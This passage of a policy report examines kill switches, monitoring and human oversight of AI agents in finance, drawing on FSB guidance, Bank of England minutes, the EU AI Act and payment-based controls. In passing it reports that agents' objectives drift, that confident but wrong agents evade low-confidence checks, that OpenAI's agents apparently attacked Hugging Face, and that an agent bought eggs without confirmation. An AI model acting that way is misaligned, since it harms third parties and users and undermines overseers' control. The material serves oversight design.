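Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy aims into the agents' own objectives. A firm could, for example, instruct its agent to sell more slowly when the market is under stress. But she warned that agents' objectives can drift from the original goals, so this kind of safeguard, unlike a venue's limit on trading, could fail along with the agent.

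### Simulated markets of AI agents

The Bank is studying herding through Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched the project on 4 June 2026 with the Bank and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will build a simulated financial market in which agents based on large language models (LLMs) act as portfolio managers. They will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions. They want to see how the LLM agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

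The comparison with fixed rules matters because ordinary algorithms can herd too. Rule-based managers that all sell when a share falls by 5 per cent will sell together without any AI. Logos can show that LLMs add to the problem only if the LLMs' decisions are more alike than the rule-based managers' decisions, or become more alike under stress.

According to a poster for the BIS's *Project Logos*, the topics researchers will examine include amplification under stress and interventions that might shape the agents' behaviour. The poster doesn't specify a kill switch as one of those interventions. The planned output is a proof of concept and a report. The *Project Logos* (2026) project page, last updated on launch day, lists the work as ongoing and gives no results.

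An earlier academic simulation is closer to the setting in which a kill switch operates. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market with a persistent order book, where LLM agents with different strategies, information and starting wealth submit market and limit orders. An agent can hold a position and have unexecuted orders at the same time. BIS describes Logos in terms of portfolio allocation, so central banks may learn more from it about herding than about what happens when someone cancels an agent's orders.

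Lopez-Lira found that the agents kept consistently to their assigned strategies. This should make a single agent easier to supervise, since staff know roughly what to expect. It is less reassuring for the market as a whole, because agents that consistently follow similar instructions may sell at the same time. An agent may also keep following a strategy that no longer makes sense, so someone still has to decide when to stop the agent.

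### How much a person can check

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, consulted in June 2026 on 12 sound practices for using AI in finance. The FSB (2026) said that the practices are not an international standard and that it did not develop them to address the recent risks of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB singled out agents in the draft as a "distinct challenge for human oversight", because staff might not notice an agent straying from the firm's intentions or might not be able to intervene quickly.

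The draft also acknowledged that people cannot watch everything. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft noted that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error at any of them. If an agent takes 200 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, it has about an 87 per cent chance of making at least one error. Checking each step for 30 seconds would take a person an hour and 40 minutes per task, which would remove most of the reason for using an agent. The FSB suggested that another AI agent might sometimes have to help with the monitoring.

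Human approval works better when an agent makes a few decisions that can wait than when it makes thousands of payments a day, which leaves no comparable time for review. The Asian Banker describes a case study from the draft in which a bank's agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud and staff approve each rule before it takes effect. The system has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20 per cent.

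According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the draft suggested three controls for agents that execute transactions: human approval or dual authorisation above certain thresholds, limits on direct access to payment systems, and audit trails. A threshold on single payments does not limit their total. If a person must approve any payment above £10,000, an agent caught in a loop can still send 300 payments of £9,000, or £2.7 million, without approval. The firm also needs a cap on the running total, as ESMA recommends for sliced share orders.

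The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that closer oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", saying that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

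Shankar S, an individual respondent to the consultation, objected that the draft had no test of whether the oversight was independent of the system it oversaw. One form of oversight in the draft brought in a person when the AI's outputs had low confidence. An agent that is wrong but confident would never trigger that check. Nasdaq's dollar limit on a firm's trading avoids this flaw because the exchange counts the trades itself.

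A kill switch can also become outdated. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the final guidance that an agent's capabilities can change if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If a firm first lets an agent read invoices and later lets it pay them, a switch that only closes the invoice database will no longer be enough.

Banks appear unsure of their preparations. Stephen T, another individual respondent, cites a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. About 79 of them (34.35 per cent) named kill-switch protocols for models as the AI risk for which their institution was least prepared. This figure does not measure how many banks lack a kill switch. JPMorgan Chase, in its response, lists circuit breakers and human override mechanisms among its practices for governing agents.

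### Speed and the cost of a wrong stop

In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members, who speak for neither the Bank nor the FCA, discussed how agents might shorten decision times enough to challenge kill switches and the usual escalation process. A faster switch would help little if, as at Knight Capital, most of the delay comes from people deciding whether to use it. Some members thought firms should install predefined circuit breakers for certain higher-risk uses, which would avoid that delay.

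Other members worried that using a kill switch could itself cause harm, for example by impeding payments across the financial system. Cancelling share orders rarely has this effect, because nobody is waiting for money from an order that hasn't traded. When a payment is stopped, the recipient usually needs the money, perhaps to make a payment of their own.

Some members questioned whether AI created any new risk compared with algorithmic trading. According to the minutes, the reply was that AI systems are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. This affects testing an agent more than stopping it. A firm can rerun a conventional algorithm to reproduce a fault, but an agent may behave properly on the second run, so the firm may find it harder to tell whether a restart is safe.

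The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe a working group's four-step plan for failures in novel AI systems. A firm would identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. A firm that followed these steps strictly in order during an incident would diagnose the failure before containing it, as Knight's staff tried to do for 45 minutes. The plan works better if the firm settles the first three steps beforehand, so that a known signal triggers a stop immediately.

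Members at the same meeting distinguished fast contagion, such as an outage at a shared AI supplier that spreads within minutes, from slow contagion, in which similar errors build up across firms and become visible only when someone compares them. Kill switches suit fast contagion better, because slow contagion may not look serious enough to any single firm for it to use one. One member also thought that consumers' AI agents that drive customer behaviour at scale would need stronger controls, including kill switches. If a million savers' agents moved deposits out of the same bank, each transfer could be legitimate, and it isn't clear who would have the authority to stop them.

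### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

EU law already contains a stop requirement for some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

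The requirement applies to few of the agents discussed here. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses consumers' creditworthiness (except systems for detecting fraud) and AI that sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not include algorithmic trading or ordinary shopping. A bank's agent that decides on personal loans would therefore normally need a stop mechanism under Article 14, but an agent that pays the bank's suppliers probably would not.

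RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to withdraw orders its algorithm has already sent, whereas the stop function in Article 14 only halts the system, and reversing its earlier decisions is a separate power. If a lending agent with 2,000 applications to decide has wrongly rejected 500 when someone presses stop, the remaining 1,500 applicants are safe from the fault, but the 500 rejections stand until staff reverse them. Article 14 also has no deadline and no counterpart to the venue-held switch, and the Act does not define a "safe state". For an agent halfway through a transfer between two accounts, a safe halt might mean completing the transfer first.

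The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design then changes significantly.

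### Three purchases through one payment network

Consumers have so far mainly used AI agents for recommendations and paid for goods themselves, according to Breeden, but technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate payment too. Exchange kill switches were not designed to handle the commitments an agent can make with a card.

Suppose a traveller gives an agent a credit card and asks it to arrange a holiday. The agent uses three merchants to order a £200 camera, book a £350 hotel room and buy a £400 flight. It is about to buy £100 of museum tickets when the traveller notices that the agent has chosen the wrong month.

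| Purchase | State when the traveller intervenes | If the bank blocks the card | If the traveller contacts the merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum tickets, £100 | Not yet ordered | The payment fails | There is nothing to cancel |
| Camera, £200 | Ordered, but the shop has not accepted the order | The order may still stand | The shop can withdraw the order |
| Hotel, £350 | Confirmed, and the bank has reserved the money | The booking stands | The hotel cancels for a £50 fee |
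| Flight, £400 | Paid for, with a non-refundable ticket | The purchase stands | The airline refuses a refund |

Blocking the card saves the traveller only the £100 for the tickets. To cut the cost from £950 to £450, the traveller also has to contact the shop and the hotel. Switching off the agent has much the same effect as blocking the card, but the agent may hold the only copy of the booking references.

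The camera purchase is the closest to an unexecuted order on an exchange, because many online shops treat an order as an offer that they accept later. The flight is like a completed trade. The hotel booking has no good equivalent on an exchange, because the traveller is already committed to it but can cancel for a fee. If the agent had chosen the right month and only overpaid for the hotel, cancelling everything possible would leave the traveller with a flight and nowhere to stay, much as cancelling all orders can leave a trading firm without its hedges.

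A traveller whose AI agent buys on their behalf corresponds to the trading firm. But the company that runs the agent may be the only one able to switch it off immediately. ESMA expects a trading firm to be able to suspend outsourced algorithms without its supplier's consent, so the comparison holds only if the traveller has the same right over the agent.

No single party corresponds to the venue, because each of the three merchants holds only its own order. The payment network resembles a gateway in that all three payments pass through it, but it cannot cancel the hotel booking or stop the shop from sending the camera.

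The bank that issued the card is the nearest thing to a clearing member. Once it approves a payment, the merchant can normally expect the money, and the bank bears the loss if the traveller never repays. The bank can therefore justify setting a spending limit and refusing further payments. It risks less with a debit card, because the money comes from the traveller's own account. The traveller can dispute a payment afterwards, but this is closer to an exchange's review of erroneous trades than to a kill switch, and much slower.

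| What a market kill switch relies on | On an exchange | In the three purchases |
|---|---|---|
| A standard cancel message | All members use the venue's format | Each merchant has its own procedure and terms |
| An identity on every order | The member's trading code | A card number, which may not reveal that an agent used it |
| A venue that every order must pass through | The venue's own gateway | One network for these payments, though the agent could pay another way |
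| A guarantor with money at risk | The clearing member | The card-issuing bank, to a lesser extent |

Of the kill switch arrangements used in algorithmic trading, the guarantor carries over best to AI agents and the standard cancel message carries over worst. Merchants could in principle agree on a message asking each merchant to withdraw all orders from a given agent that the merchant had not yet accepted. To be useful, the reply would have to list which orders had been withdrawn, which were now commitments, and what it would cost to get out of those commitments. Breeden's concern about "walled gardens" applies here because AI firms and payment systems are each developing their own protocols for agents to deal with merchants. If the protocols remain separate, stopping an agent may require a different cancel message for each one.

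### Giving each agent an identity

An exchange can tell from the trading code which firm to call about a runaway algorithm, as one did with Citigroup's router in 2021. Outside exchanges, the injured party may not know whose agent caused the damage. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how long it can take to identify the responsible party.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Attack on the AI company Hugging Face |
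| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. OpenAI could stop the agents, but it traced the attack to them four days after the victim's disclosure and a week after the attack had ended. By then it could only prevent further harm. The dates do not show when each company first noticed a problem, so detection time cannot be separated from decision time as it was for Knight and Citigroup.

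In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose addressing such problems with shared technical systems outside the agents. Each agent could have its own identifier, tied where necessary to the person or company responsible for it. "Oversight layers" would monitor an agent and let someone intervene, and separate channels would keep agents' traffic apart from other online activity. "Rollbacks" would undo an agent's actions.

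The identifier serves the same purpose as a trading code, and the oversight layer could contain a kill switch. Rollbacks go further because they undo completed transactions. A rollback would have helped the traveller with the £400 flight, but either the airline would have had to bear the cost of the agent's mistake or someone would have had to compensate it. Exchanges rarely undo trades, for much the same reason.

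An identifier is useful only if it still applies when one agent delegates to another. If the traveller's agent passes the hotel search to a travel company's agent, and that second agent books under its own identifier, stopping the first would leave the second free to book again. Merchants or payment networks would need a record of which agent acted for which, much as providers of direct electronic access must distinguish the order flows of their clients' own clients. JPMorgan Chase's list of practices includes traceable actions and clearly delegated authority, but a bank can enforce these only on agents it controls or admits to its systems.

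Identifiers also reduce privacy. A payment network that could recognise every agent could build a detailed record of what each owner had asked their agent to do. One way to limit this would be to show merchants only the agent's identifier and reveal the owner's name only when something goes wrong.

### Payment access as a kill switch

If there is no single venue that all agents must pass through, a government might try to stop them through the payment system instead. Denton (2025) argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that withdrawing an agent's access to payments could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". The post appeared on a Bank of England staff blog and does not represent the Bank's views. Payments are suited to stopping agents because they are easy to measure, can be blocked, and run through a small number of large institutions. Banks already block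 some payments under money-laundering and sanctions rules.

Denton, drawing partly on Chan and colleagues, suggests that regulators could require people to register wallets controlled by agents, cap the wallets' spending or restrict what they can buy. A person could review unusual transactions. An authority could also have a power, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations. These restrictions would not apply to people's own payments, so the financial system would have two tiers.

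In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade with each other, and ask how "permeable" it should be, meaning how easily its transactions affect the human economy. They expect it to be highly permeable unless someone deliberately designs it otherwise. A cap on agents' wallets would make it less permeable. If 10,000 agents could each move no more than £100 a day into the human economy, a fault that affected all of them could move at most £1 million a day. The cap would work even if nobody noticed the fault, but it would also prevent an agent from buying the £400 flight.

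Denton's claim that agents cannot act at a meaningful scale without financial access is probably too strong. Blocking an agent's payments would not stop it from sending messages, changing files or using computing time that someone has already paid for. The proposal is better suited to agents that do harm by spending money.

Even then, a payment network may not notice anything wrong. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including delivery charges and a tip, without asking for confirmation. To the bank, that looks like a normal grocery bill. If 10,000 agents made the same mistake, their owners would lose $310,000 in total, and none would come near a spending limit. Only the owners know what they asked for, so they have better information than the network, just as a trading firm has better information than the venue.

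Agents could also avoid the regulated system by paying in cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most economic activity still depends on ordinary money and that authorities can watch the points where people exchange one for the other. He adds that enforcement need not be perfect if it creates enough friction. This answer is reasonable for an agent trying to hire workers or buy equipment, but weaker for agents that trade only with each other, because they can keep their money in cryptocurrency.

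The most serious difficulty is the damage from a mistaken or excessive stop. If a payment network serves a million agents built on one model and 1,000 of them malfunction, blocking the model also stops 999,000 agents that were working properly, some of which may be paying wages or medical bills. The consortium's example of a kill switch that impedes payments applies especially to a switch at the centre of the payment system. Stopping agents by identifier would do less harm, provided the network could find the 1,000 faulty ones quickly enough.

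An institution would also need to hold the central power to stop agents. Denton suggests that a central bank could hold it where financial stability is at risk, that consumer regulators could oversee registration, or that a new authority could take on the whole task. He emphasises that access would be revocable and that regulators could scale back the policy if fears about agents proved exaggerated, but he does not discuss who would restore a blocked agent's access or how its owner could appeal. By contrast, a trading firm blocked on Globex learns whom it must persuade to restore its access.
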